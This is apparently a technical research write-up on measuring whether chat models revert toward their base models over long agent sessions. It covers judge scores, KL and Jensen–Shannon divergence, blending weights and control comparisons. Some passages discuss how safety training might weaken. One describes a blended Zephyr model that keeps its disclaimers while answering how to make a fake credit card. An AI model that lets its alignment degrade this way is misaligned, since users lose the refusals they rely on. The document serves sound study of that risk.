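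The size of the effect is less certain across the full set of 57 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of only +0.165, and the averages from five judge models ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, but the judges agreed on which models drifted more. Among models released later in 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20 over ten sessions, while GPT-6 had almost none.

Because a model acting as judge may have biases of its own, Ding and colleagues also built a **text-feature fingerprint** that needs no judge. A short program measures six features of each answer:

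- how often it uses disclaimers such as "as an AI";
- how often it uses personal phrases such as "I prefer";
- whether it names a specific choice, such as Python, with a personal phrase and no disclaimer;
- the number of em dashes;
- the number of paragraph breaks;
- the logarithm of its length.

The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of features that varies most across the answers. In 600 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, this combination accounted for 35% of the variation, and paragraph breaks contributed most to it. Answers that ranked high on it were longer, more broken up and more personal, and were the ones the judge had marked as drifted. The judge's labels therefore probably reflect a real difference. This doesn't show a move towards the base model, since long answers in many short paragraphs could just as easily come from post-training.

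The change also affected practical tasks. When models were asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, the typical answers of four Claude models were 1.5 to 10 times as long after the real session as after filler, depending on the model and session. Stricter requests, such as for a one-word answer, showed no such effect. A reminder of about 78 tokens, which stated that the model has no preferences and included a correctly brief answer, restored the scores almost completely. But it also raised the scores of models that had not drifted, and unrelated reminders with the same structure recovered part of the loss, so the recovery is poor evidence about what caused the drift.

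### Early onset and the role of content

The gap mostly appeared early in the session, whereas it should have kept growing if drift built up with length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of +0.68 after the first message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five messages but reached +0.68 by the twenty-fifth, and Claude Opus 4.1 developed no clear gap in the first 1,500 messages. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first point measured and then declined slightly.

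These later measurements are limited evidence about the effect of length, because in the main runs the model received only a fixed window of the session, roughly 30,000 characters. Its context was therefore not much longer after 8,800 messages than after 1,300. Ding and colleagues also repeated the measurement with untruncated sessions. The gap changed by only 0.01 points from beginning to end, but the uncertainty was about ±0.18 points.

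Compaction, in which the software replaces older messages with a summary to save space, made little difference either. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points. This is what one would expect if the drift depends on the kind of text in the context rather than on its length.

The strongest evidence for that reading comes from two further controls. When the researchers shuffled a session, or replaced it with one from an unrelated project, the scores stayed within 0.02 points of those after the original session. Context that looked like real agent work was therefore enough to change the model's behaviour, even without a particular history to follow. In the same Claude model, Claude Code sessions produced about twice as much drift as Codex CLI sessions. The model may have picked up the manner of another Claude model more readily, but the two sets of sessions also differed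 in other ways.

### What the filler subtracts

Real content shifted behaviour more than filler of equal length in this experiment, which supports adaptation, at least for how models talk about themselves. The experiment cannot test reversion because Ding and colleagues did not measure a base model. A confident preference for Python might be closer to how the base model would continue the session, or to how some other assistant would.

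The choice of filler makes this worse. In one set of controls, scores with no context were 0.684 points higher than after real sessions, while scores after filler were only 0.200 points higher, so the filler alone lowered scores by almost half a point. Some of that drop may be ordinary confusion. But "lorem ipsum" is common on unfinished web pages and rare in conversations with an assistant, so it could itself push a chat model towards its base. Comparing real sessions with filler subtracts every effect of the filler, including any reversion due to length. A test of reversion therefore has to report the scores after filler and with no context separately, and should try several kinds of filler.

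Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the main session, so the other 22 of the 23 models were also continuing a transcript written by a different model. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test each model on its own transcripts. Their follow-up on an open model, Qwen3-32B, found a positive gap in all 57 sessions, but Alibaba never released that model's base. Repeating the experiment on Olmo 3 or Apertus 1.5 would remove this obstacle. The chat model could write its own sessions, and the base model could read every copy up to the same question, allowing the experimenter to compare the two models' probabilities for the answer.

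## Measuring divergence from the paired base model

An experimenter can measure how far a chat model is from its base model at some point in a conversation by having the chat model write a reply, then comparing the probabilities both models assign to each token of that reply. If the chat model is reverting, the difference should shrink as the conversation gets longer. How strong this evidence of reversion is depends on how the experimenter averages the results and what text the base model is given before the reply.

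### The procedure

1. Cut each context at several lengths, such as 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens, and add the same probe question at each cut. Have the chat model write about 20 replies at each length, sampling from its full distribution.
2. Feed each reply to both models one token at a time, and record the probabilities each model gives to every possible next token. This is **teacher forcing**, which means scoring a fixed text instead of letting the model write its own. Both models then predict from the same words, even where the base model would have written something else.
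3. Remove the chat template's special tokens from both distributions, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 1.
4. Compute the divergence between the two distributions at each position in the reply.
5. Average the results by position in the reply, separately for each length of context.

These steps estimate the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole replies. Nobody can compute that directly, because it is a sum over every reply the models could write. But it equals the sum of the divergences at the individual tokens, averaged over replies from the chat model:

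KL(chat‖base) = E[ Σₜ KL( P_chat(· | *c*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ P_base(· | *c*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ) ]

Here *c* is the context, *y* is a reply sampled from the chat model, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the reply before token *t*. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compare this method with a simpler and more common one, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the sampled tokens only. Both methods are right on average. Amini and colleagues prove that the exact calculation at each token never has higher variance than the simpler method. It also cannot give a negative result, which the simpler method sometimes does. The replies must be sampled from the chat model's own distribution, so they cannot come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

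The special tokens need separate treatment because the base model may never have seen them in training, in which case its probabilities for them mean little. Suppose the chat model, near the end of its answer, gives a probability of 0.50 to the marker that ends its turn, and 0.40, 0.075 and 0.025 to three words that would continue the answer. The base model gives the marker only 0.001 and divides the rest among the same three words in the ratio 2:3:5. The divergence at this position is 3.2 nats, nearly all of it due to the marker. If the marker is removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the chat model's become 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the divergence is 0.89 nats.

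The probability of the end-of-turn marker is still worth recording. Post-training teaches a model when to stop, so a chat model that no longer ended its turns would show one of the clearer signs of reversion. Without the marker, the per-token results no longer add up exactly to the divergence between whole replies, but this matters little when comparing the same positions at different context lengths.

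Averaging over whole replies would be a mistake, because divergence usually falls as a reply goes on. Suppose it is 1.0 nat per token for the first 50 tokens of every reply and 0.2 nats after that, however long the conversation has been. A 100-token reply then averages 0.6 nats, and a 400-token reply averages 0.3. A chat model whose replies only grew from 100 to 400 tokens would seem to have moved halfway to its base model. *SAVeR²* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, avoids this by averaging separately at each token position. But only long replies reach the later positions, so the averages there leave out short replies and are unrepresentative.

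The tokens in one reply resemble each other, and so do replies to the same conversation, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole conversations. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), which examines how a prompt changes the probabilities a model gives to the words of a poem, similarly resamples whole poems.

### Five measures

Suppose that a reply can open with only three tokens, "Sure", "Well" and "I". The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The **KL divergence** of the chat model from the base model takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each token, and weights it by the chat model's probability:

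KL(chat‖base) = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.20) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.50)
= 1.109 − 0.104 − 0.115 = 0.89 nats.

A divergence of 0.89 nats means that the chat model typically gives its own next token about 2.4 times the probability that the base model does, since e^0.89 is about 2.4. A single sampled token is a poor guide to this divergence. In the example, "Sure" would give an estimate of 1.39 nats, "Well" −0.69 and "I" −2.30, and the chat model writes "Well" or "I" a fifth of the time.

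The reverse, KL(base‖chat), uses the base model's probabilities as the weights and gives 1.08 nats. **Jensen–Shannon divergence** is the same in either order. It is the mean of the KL divergences of each model's distribution from the average of the two, here 0.50, 0.225 and 0.275, and comes to 0.22 nats. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Two cruder measures come from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). Both are computed only for the token the chat model chose. **Base rank** is that token's position in the base model's ranking of tokens from most to least probable, and **base probability** is the probability the base model gives it.

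| Measure | In the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL(chat‖base) | 0.89 nats | Most changes in continuations that the base model favours and the chat model avoids |
| KL(base‖chat) | 1.08 nats | Most changes in habits that the base model finds improbable |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.22 nats | Further separation once the distributions barely overlap |
| Base rank of "Sure" | 3 | How probable the token is, and all other tokens |
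| Base probability of "Sure" | 0.20 | The chat model's own confidence, and all other tokens |

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence could matter a good deal for detecting reversion, because reversion might begin with the return of continuations that post-training had suppressed. Suppose that early in the conversation the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.0005 and "Sure" 0.8495, and later reaches the figures above. KL(chat‖base) falls only from 1.12 to 0.89 nats, while KL(base‖chat) falls from 3.37 to 1.08. An experimenter who computed only KL(chat‖base) could easily overlook the change.

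Computing KL(base‖chat) for whole replies requires replies written by the base model, cut off where it begins the user's next message. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares a model before and after training, and computes each direction of the KL on text from the model named first. On the chat model's replies, KL(base‖chat) is still a valid comparison at each token, but the sum over tokens doesn't measure the divergence between the two models' whole replies.

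Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, preferred Jensen–Shannon divergence, partly because no extreme value can dominate the average and partly because it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. Keeping only the most probable tokens creates such zeros. The researchers computed most of their divergences on the tokens that made up the top 70% of each model's probability. In the three-token example, this would leave the chat model with only "Sure" and the base model with only "I" and "Well". The Jensen–Shannon divergence would rise from 0.22 to its maximum of 0.69, and the KL divergence would be infinite.

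Meng and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they estimated the full distributions, so the shortcut did not harm their study. A test of reversion should avoid it, because the discarded tokens include those whose return would be the strongest evidence of reversion. Storing the full probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 400 kilobytes per position, but a program can avoid this by computing the divergence immediately and keeping only the result.

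Base rank is the easiest measure to understand but perhaps also the easiest to misread, because it can count a position as perfect agreement even when the two models' probabilities differ widely. If the chat model gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.35, the token may well rank first for both. When a value changes, none of the five measures shows which model's predictions changed.

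### What the base model reads

The chat model's input is always the real conversation. The base model's input can be the same transcript, or it can be the probe question without the rest of the conversation, placed in a short neutral document that stays the same at every context length, such as a web page with one question and the start of one answer.

If both models receive the transcript, the divergence measures how much difference post-training makes at that point in that text. This is the more natural reading of "distance from the base model", but the base model is not a fixed reference, because it also responds to the conversation, possibly more strongly than the chat model does. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that added context lowered performance on a test of factual relations by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5% in the base models of three families,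 and by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5% in their instruction-tuned versions. On a second dataset, about values, instruction tuning helped in some families but not in others.

With the neutral document, the divergence measures how far the chat model's answer is from what the base model would write without the conversation. This reference is fixed, so any change must come from the chat model. The drawback is that the chat model's context now contains information that the base model's doesn't. If a user said earlier that her daughter is called Ana, a later reply may contain the name, which the base model could hardly have predicted. The divergence then rises for a reason unrelated to post-training. The probe questions should therefore make sense without the conversation, and ideally the answers should not draw on it.

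Researchers have already compared models that read different contexts. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) trains a model to answer a task that the user reveals bit by bit as it would have if it had received the whole task at once. The training signal is the KL divergence between the model reading the conversation and a frozen copy of the starting model reading the complete request, with both given the same partial answer. The method counts only tokens in the final answer. The frozen copy had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure reversion, but comparing models on a neutral document requires the same calculation.

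*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) offers a usable format for the document itself. It measures how varied a set of replies is by having a base model read them one after another under headings such as "Response A" and score only the words of each reply. The paper recommends a base model because a chat model might give lower probabilities even to fluent text if it goes against the model's alignment training.

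The two ways of setting up the base model should differ most in the first few tokens of a reply, before the reply itself gives both versions something in common to go on. *Production and Perception in LLMs* models the fading influence of a prompt with the curve

*y* = *a* e^(−*bx*) + *c*,

where *x* is the position in the text, *a* is the extra difference at the start, *b* is the rate at which it fades, and *c* is the part that never does. An experimenter could fit the same curve to the divergence at each context length and see whether *a* or *c* changes. The study left out the first ten tokens because they were too variable. A test of reversion can't afford to, since a chat model often settles whether it will refuse within its first few words.

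The effect of a role marker doesn't always fade over the course of a message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message, so that only the role marker differed. In one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the internal difference between the assistant and user versions was as large in the last third of the message as in the first, while the difference between the user and system versions halved. The assistant marker also changed the model's next-token predictions throughout the text. The effect varied widely across 25 open models, and about half didn't treat the assistant's role differently from the others.

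Whichever format each model reads, it therefore has to stay the same from the shortest context to the longest.

### Divergence within a single reply

Lin and colleagues made the best-known measurements of a chat model against its base, though the models are now old. They had Llama 2 7B chat answer 1,000 requests by greedy decoding, then scored each token with the base model. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of similar size had similarly few tokens outside the top three. The tokens outside the top three mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" or the start of an apology. Facts mostly came from tokens that both models ranked first.

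The divergence also fell as the reply went on. The average base rank dropped below five soon after the fifth token, and the base probability of the chosen token kept rising, approaching 1 at the end of some replies. The simplest explanation is that the base model adapted to the assistant's text. The base model's context included the reply so far, and a reply that begins "Thank you for asking! The" leaves little doubt about what kind of text it is. The fall in divergence therefore shouldn't be read as the chat model reverting within a paragraph. Greedy decoding probably exaggerated the fall, because it tends to produce predictable text.

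Divergence from a base model can rise again after falling. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, measured how often two models disagreed about the most probable next token in answers to mathematics and science problems. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its rate of disagreement with a small Qwen2.5 base model fell steeply to about 0.2, then rose and stayed at around 0.3. The rate for an ordinary chat model and its base fell and stayed low.

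The reasoning model had 32 billion parameters and the base model 1.5 billion, so part of the disagreement may come from the larger model's greater ability. Size can't explain all of it, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed closely with the large one from the beginning. But that small model was trained on similar reasoning data, and a comparison between the 32-billion-parameter model and a base model of the same size would have been far easier to interpret.

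The same study found that most disagreements came at the start of a sentence, where the reasoning model often wrote "Wait" or "Perhaps". The disagreement rate fell from about 0.4 to 0.15 within a few tokens, then rose again at the start of the next sentence. This pattern could also mislead a test of long conversations. If a chat model's sentences became longer, a smaller share of its tokens would come at the start of a sentence, so its average divergence would fall even if it began and continued sentences in the same way. Reporting the results by position in the sentence, as well as in the reply, would reveal this.

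Meng and colleagues used better-matched models. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained directly from it by reinforcement learning. They measured the divergence over 32 answers to each problem in a mathematics competition. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. It was highest at the start of the reply, declined through the middle and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. A version made by supervised fine-tuning differed from the base model at many more positions throughout the reply, but also differed most near the start.

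The few positions where the models differed had a large effect on accuracy. For the version that had changed least, the researchers let the base model choose the next token wherever the two models diverged strongly. Changing about 5% of the tokens, or 29 in a typical answer, cut accuracy from 25.5% to about 8%, the base model's own level. Most of the replacements were reasonable words in themselves. A chat model could therefore lose much of what it learned in post-training while its average divergence hardly changed, so an experimenter should report the highest percentiles along with the mean.

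*SAVeR²*, which compares a reasoning model before and after safety training, shows that the pattern also depends on the subject. With the paper's own training method, KL divergence stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer on safety questions, but was very low throughout on general questions. A probe about a recipe could therefore give quite a different curve from one about a dangerous request in the same conversation.

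All of these studies track position within one reply, usually to a single question. They don't measure conversation length, and their results don't obviously extend to it. In a conversation, a new user message and a new set of markers come before every reply, and each reply starts again from its first token, where the divergence tends to be greatest. That early peak might be just as high in the fiftieth reply as in the first, or it might shrink a little each time, and the studies give no reason to expect either. They do provide a baseline, because any effect of conversation length has to show up as a difference between replies at the same position.

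### Divergence over turns, measured against GPT-4.1

*Drift No More?* measures KL divergence at each turn, but it compares the models with GPT-4.1, a chat model from OpenAI, rather than with their own base models. In one task, Llama 3.1 models had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, always as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user pushed for a chattier style. In another, Llama and Qwen models played the customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated but did not grow steadily. Reminding the models of the customer's goal twice lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model.

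GPT-4.1 is not the base of any of these models, so the result provides little evidence about reversion. There are also reasons to doubt the measurement itself.

KL divergence compares probabilities for the same set of tokens, but Llama and GPT-4.1 divide text into tokens differently. If one tokenizer splits "drifting" into "drift" and "ing" and another splits it into "dr" and "ifting", none of the tokens match. *SimpleOPD* (2026), a paper on training one model to imitate another, matches two tokens only when they cover exactly the same stretch of text. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) copied log probabilities position by position from a Qwen3 base model to Phi-4-mini, which produced errors of 95% to 105%, about as large as the values themselves. A proper alignment method reduced the errors to hundredths of a percent. *Drift No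 More?* does not explain how it matched tokens.

GPT-4.1's probabilities are also hard to access. According to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, users can get log probabilities only for tokens in a model's own output. They can't submit a reply by Llama and get GPT-4.1's probability for each token, so teacher forcing is impossible. A token's log probability is also available only if the token is among the 20 most likely, according to the documentation of OpenAI's Java library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*.

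A researcher has to assume a probability for each missing token, and the result depends on that assumption. If the missing tokens hold 10% of Llama's probability, then assuming that GPT-4.1 gives each of them a probability of one in a billion, instead of one in a million, adds 0.69 nats to the divergence. OpenAI also plans to shut GPT-4.1 down on 14 January 2027, after which nobody could repeat the experiment.

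In the customer simulations, the researchers compared replies each model wrote itself. By the second or third word, the two models were usually continuing different sentences, so a difference between their distributions may be due more to the different sentences than to the models.

The published figures are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself, which should be near zero, is given as less than 0.05 in one place, about 0.7 in another and 1.8 in a third. The models' average divergence is 5.8 to 6.9 nats in one summary and 0.25 to 0.53 in another, with no explanation of the gap.

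The claim that drift settles at an equilibrium rests largely on a regression. The researchers fitted the change in divergence from one turn to the next, *D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ, as a straight line *a* + *bD*ₜ, and took a negative *b* as evidence of a force that pulls the model back. But *b* would also be negative without such a force if the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a mean μ. A high value would usually be followed by a lower one because most values are lower. The expected change would be μ − *D*ₜ, so the slope would be −1.

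Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25, about what independent noise would produce. The most extreme, −2.44, contradicts an equilibrium, because a deviation of 1 nat would become −1.44 nats at the next turn and about 2.1 nats at the turn after that. With only eight turns to fit, such a slope is most likely due to chance. The data do count against rapid, steady growth in divergence over eight turns, but that is a weaker finding than an equilibrium.

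An open chat model and its paired base share a vocabulary, and an experimenter can run both on any text, so tokenizers and access are not a problem. But the divergence can still vary widely from one reply to the next, which can hide a slow trend or look like one. Comparing many conversations at a few well-separated lengths is therefore safer than fitting a curve to a handful of successive turns.

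## Finding out which model moved, and in which direction

The divergence between a chat model and its base can shrink even if the chat model behaves exactly as it did in the first turn, because the base model also adapts to the transcript.

### How far a transcript can move a base model

Lin and colleagues tested how much text it takes to make a base model answer like an assistant. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful and honest assistant and three example exchanges before the user's question, for a total of 1,011 tokens, and doesn't change the model's parameters. The example answers read like a chat model's, with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a short summary. In one, the assistant declines to explain the best way to torture a friend who stole money.

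GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The Llama 2 70B base model averaged 3.33 with only a simple template around the question and 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its chat version. With a 543-token prompt containing one example instead of three, it still averaged 4.62. The smaller Llama 2 7B base model averaged 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below the 4.47 of its chat version.

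Safety improved more than any other quality, from 1.50 to 4.96 in the 70B model. This complicates comparing refusals, because a base model with a few refusals in its context may start to refuse as well. If the two models refuse equally often late in a conversation, the base model may have changed rather than the chat model.

Answers with similar scores could still be worded differently. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) measured the share of distinct word stems that two answers have in common. On two sets of questions, Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to the same question had an average overlap with one another of 0.34 and 0.36. With the best prompts, the base model's answers had an overlap with the chat model's of 0.33 and 0.31.

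That comparison makes the base model look closer to the chat model than it is. The researchers counted only the closest of five base answers, and the best prompts included a summary of the answer the base model had to imitate. Examples written by the chat model brought the base model closer than examples written by people did, which is more relevant here because a long conversation is full of such examples. Lin and colleagues suggest using the earlier turns of a chat as examples.

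The models in both studies are old. Lin and colleagues tracked the two models' probabilities within single answers, but neither study tracked them across the turns of a conversation. It is therefore unclear how quickly a current base model approaches its chat version, though one pretrained on assistant text may need very little prompting to do so. The reference model in *Drift No More?* could adapt to the conversation in the same way, so the divergence there could stay level even if both models changed a lot.

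### Three changes with the same result

Suppose again that a reply can open only with "Sure", "Well" or "I". After a short context, the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The KL divergence of the chat model from the base model is 0.89 nats. After a long context, this divergence falls to about 0.1 nats. The table shows three changes that could have caused the fall. "Own shift" is the divergence of a model's distribution after the long context from the same model's distribution after the short one.

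| What happened | Chat model, long context | Base model, long context | Chat from base, both at long context | Chat model's own shift | Base model's own shift | Chat at long context from base at short context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model reverted | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.11 |
| The base model adapted to the transcript | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
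| The chat model's distribution flattened | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.12 |

The fourth column contains the usual measurement, and its three values are too close for any real experiment to distinguish. Only the first of the three changes is reversion. If the base model adapted, the chat model hasn't drifted. If the chat model's distribution flattened, its answer has become less certain, but the model hasn't gained the base model's preference for "I" over "Well".

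### Comparing each model with itself

To tell these apart, an experimenter needs four next-token distributions at every position, one from the chat model and one from the base model after both a short context and a long one. All four must be for the same text, so the experimenter fixes a set of replies to a probe question and scores them by teacher forcing with each model after each context. Half the replies should come from the chat model after the short context and half after the long one, since each half will contain more of the words that the model made likely in that context.

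Each model's own shift then shows whether it moved. In the example, the chat model's own shift is zero, so it was the base model that adapted. Holding the base reference fixed gives the same answer, because the chat model remains 0.89 nats from the base model's short-context distribution.

In a real conversation both models will probably move, which can make the usual measurement even more misleading. Suppose the chat model reverted as in the table, giving "Sure" a probability of 0.40, while the base model adapted and gave it 0.60. The base model would then sound more like an assistant than the chat model, but the divergence between them would be only 0.09 nats. An experimenter who measured only the divergence would report that the two models had become almost the same.

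These comparisons can't distinguish reversion from flattening, because in both cases the chat model moved by about half a nat and ended up closer to the fixed base reference. The experimenter also has to know which direction it moved.

### Fitting a weight between the two models

One way to measure direction is to ask how well a blend of the two original distributions reproduces the chat model's new one. The blend is

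*p* ∝ chat^(1−λ) · base^λ,

where both distributions come from the short context and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A weight λ of 0 gives the original chat model and a weight of 1 gives the original base model. At λ = 0.5, each token's value is the square root of the product of its two probabilities. That gives 0.40, 0.21 and 0.16 for the three tokens, and about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.21 after rescaling.

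The experimenter looks for the λ that minimises the divergence of the observed long-context distribution from the blend. Whatever divergence remains is the part of the change that the fit leaves unexplained. At the best λ, with *q* as the observed distribution,

KL(*q*‖chat) = KL(*q*‖blend) + KL(blend‖chat).

The unexplained share is therefore KL(*q*‖blend) divided by KL(*q*‖chat), much like the unexplained variance in a regression. For the chat model that reverted, the best λ is 0.71. The fit leaves 0.008 of the 0.53 nats unexplained, or 1.5%.

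The flattened distribution, where no reversion occurred, fits even better. Its best λ is 0.67, and the blend matches the observed 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 almost exactly, with less than 0.1% unexplained. At this position, the fit therefore supports reversion more strongly when none occurred than when it did.

It fails because the base model has no strong favourite here, so moving towards it is nearly the same as becoming less certain. The base model is often this uncertain at the positions that alignment changes. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared base models with their aligned versions, and counted a position as alignment-related if the aligned model's favourite token was outside the base model's top three. The base model gave its own favourite a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but those included more than 80% of the alignment-related ones.

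The most useful positions are the rarer ones where the base model confidently predicts a different token from the chat model. Suppose the chat model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the base model gives them 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. A blend with λ = 0.67 gives about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55. Flattening cannot produce this, because it brings the probabilities closer to a third each but keeps the tokens in the same order.

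*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Raising the sampling temperature flattens a model's output distribution without changing its underlying preferences. The paper instead restores selected layers of a post-trained model to their pretrained state, which can bring back kinds of answer that post-training had made rare.

The fit can allow for flattening by giving the two models separate exponents:

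*p* ∝ chat^*s* · base^λ.

Pure flattening lowers *s* below 1 and leaves λ at 0, while reversion raises λ by as much as it lowers *s*. With three tokens at one position, two exponents can match any result, so the experimenter has to fit them jointly across thousands of positions. Fitting one pair of values for each context length would then show whether λ grows as the conversation gets longer.

### What the weight means

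The blend multiplies probabilities, but an experimenter could instead take an ordinary weighted average of them. The reverted distribution in the table is exactly one third of the original chat distribution plus two thirds of the base distribution. Fitted this way, the reverted distribution has no residual and the flattened one has a residual of 0.008 nats, the opposite of the earlier result.

The two formulas represent different ideas of reversion. An ordinary average describes a model that sometimes behaves as an assistant and sometimes as a base model, as in the mixture Wolf and colleagues proposed. The multiplied blend describes a model in which the whole effect of post-training has weakened. Nobody knows which would be closer to the truth, so an experimenter should decide how to choose between them before fitting both.

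The second interpretation has some mathematical support. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, considered reinforcement learning that rewards good replies but penalises divergence from a reference model. If *r* is a reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model is

chat ∝ base · e^(*r*/β),

taking the base model as the reference. Substituting this into the blend gives

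chat^(1−λ) · base^λ ∝ base · e^((1−λ)*r*/β).

This is the model that the same training would have produced with a penalty of β/(1−λ), so a λ of 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the penalty. The result is exact for whole replies but approximate when a program blends the models one token at a time. Real post-training also includes other stages. Liu and colleagues mostly used a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, though they note that a pretrained model would also work.

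Their demonstration suggests what partial reversion might look like. They asked blends of two versions of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. The reference version gave instructions, and the fully aligned version advised strongly against it. With five sixths of the weight on the reference, the blend's response included a statement that it did not condone criminal activities, followed by a general overview. A chat model that had partly reverted might likewise keep giving disclaimers after it stops refusing.

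Other researchers have blended a chat model with its own base. To get more varied stories, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) gave the two models' log probabilities equal weight (λ = 0.5) in *Mind the Gap*. Variety increased in four of the five models, all except Llama 3.1 8B, and quality did not fall. However, they blended only the tokens that made up the top 95% of the chat model's probability, because their early attempts without this limit often produced poor text. A test of reversion couldn't use the same limit, because the limit would remove the tokens that post-training had suppressed most.

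*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reproduce such a blend, and *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion models. Fei and colleagues used an ordinary average of a base model and a smaller aligned model as a baseline for their method.

All these methods choose a weight to generate text. The proposal here is to estimate the weight from a chat model that has drifted, and to combine that estimate with each model's own shift and a fixed base reference. Nobody seems to have tried this on long conversations. It would be easy to check first on artificial cases, by blending the two models at λ = 0.3, raising the temperature of an unblended copy, and seeing whether the analysis recovers the weight for the blend and finds none for the copy.

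### An unrelated base model as a control

A good fit to the paired base model could also mean that the chat model has moved towards ordinary web text, which every base model predicts to some extent. To check this, the experimenter should repeat the fit with base models from other developers. Suppose an unrelated base model gives "Sure", "Well" and "I" probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The best blend with this model leaves 14% of the reverted chat model's change unexplained, compared with 1.5% for the paired base. If the unrelated models fitted as well as the paired one, the fit would not be evidence of a return to that particular base.

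In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) used this kind of control to detect whether one model derives from another. They gave both models many random prompts and counted how often their first output tokens matched. They inferred a relationship only if the suspected parent matched the other model significantly more often than each of several unrelated models did. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of those that existed.

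They warn that the result depends on the choice of control models. The suspected parent will too easily outscore a control that differs greatly from it, while models trained on similar data may agree by coincidence. For a test of reversion, the best controls are probably base models of similar size and age, with the same tokenizer if possible. A chat model already resembles its own base before any drift, so the comparison must use the *change* in its distribution, not its overall similarity to each base.

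### The sibling test

Reversion should make sibling models (chat models that share a base) more alike. The experimenter can measure this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two siblings on the same text. The calculation doesn't use the base model, so the base model's adaptation to the transcript can't produce a false result.

Models from the same lineage already resemble each other in short conversations. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared models by the tokens they favour and found that a random pair from the same lineage has a higher similarity score than a random pair from different lineages about 86% of the time. *Stemma* (2026) similarly found that when models must choose among a fixed set of answers, related models divide the possible questions among those answers in more similar ways than unrelated models do. Similarity late in a conversation therefore has to be compared with similarity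 early in the same conversation to show whether the models have become more alike.

The siblings must also read different conversations before they answer the same probe question, because they could grow alike by adapting to the same text. Ko and Geiping's debate experiments suggest how strong this effect can be. When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer in meaning than when each had debated a copy of itself. For one pair of OpenAI models, the figure was 68%.

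The test also requires pairs of unrelated chat models, because any two models might become more alike if both became less polished. Suppose the divergence between siblings fell from 0.20 to 0.12 nats. If the divergence between unrelated models also fell by 0.08, from 0.30 to 0.22, the siblings' shared base would have made no visible difference. If it stayed at 0.30, the case for reversion would be much stronger.

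In Ko and Geiping's main experiment, published in June 2026, two copies of a model took opposite sides on one of 20 controversial topics, such as zoos or the death penalty, and debated for 20 turns (10 for Claude Opus 4.5 because of its cost). The researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. The debates began in a shared region of this 384-dimensional space and ended in a different region for each model. The same pattern appeared when the copies had no sides to defend, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places.

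Ko and Geiping gave each model a separation score, which is the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own final messages. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The researchers treat any score above 1 as separation, but their formula can't give a score below 1, and two models with identical sets of final messages would score 2.

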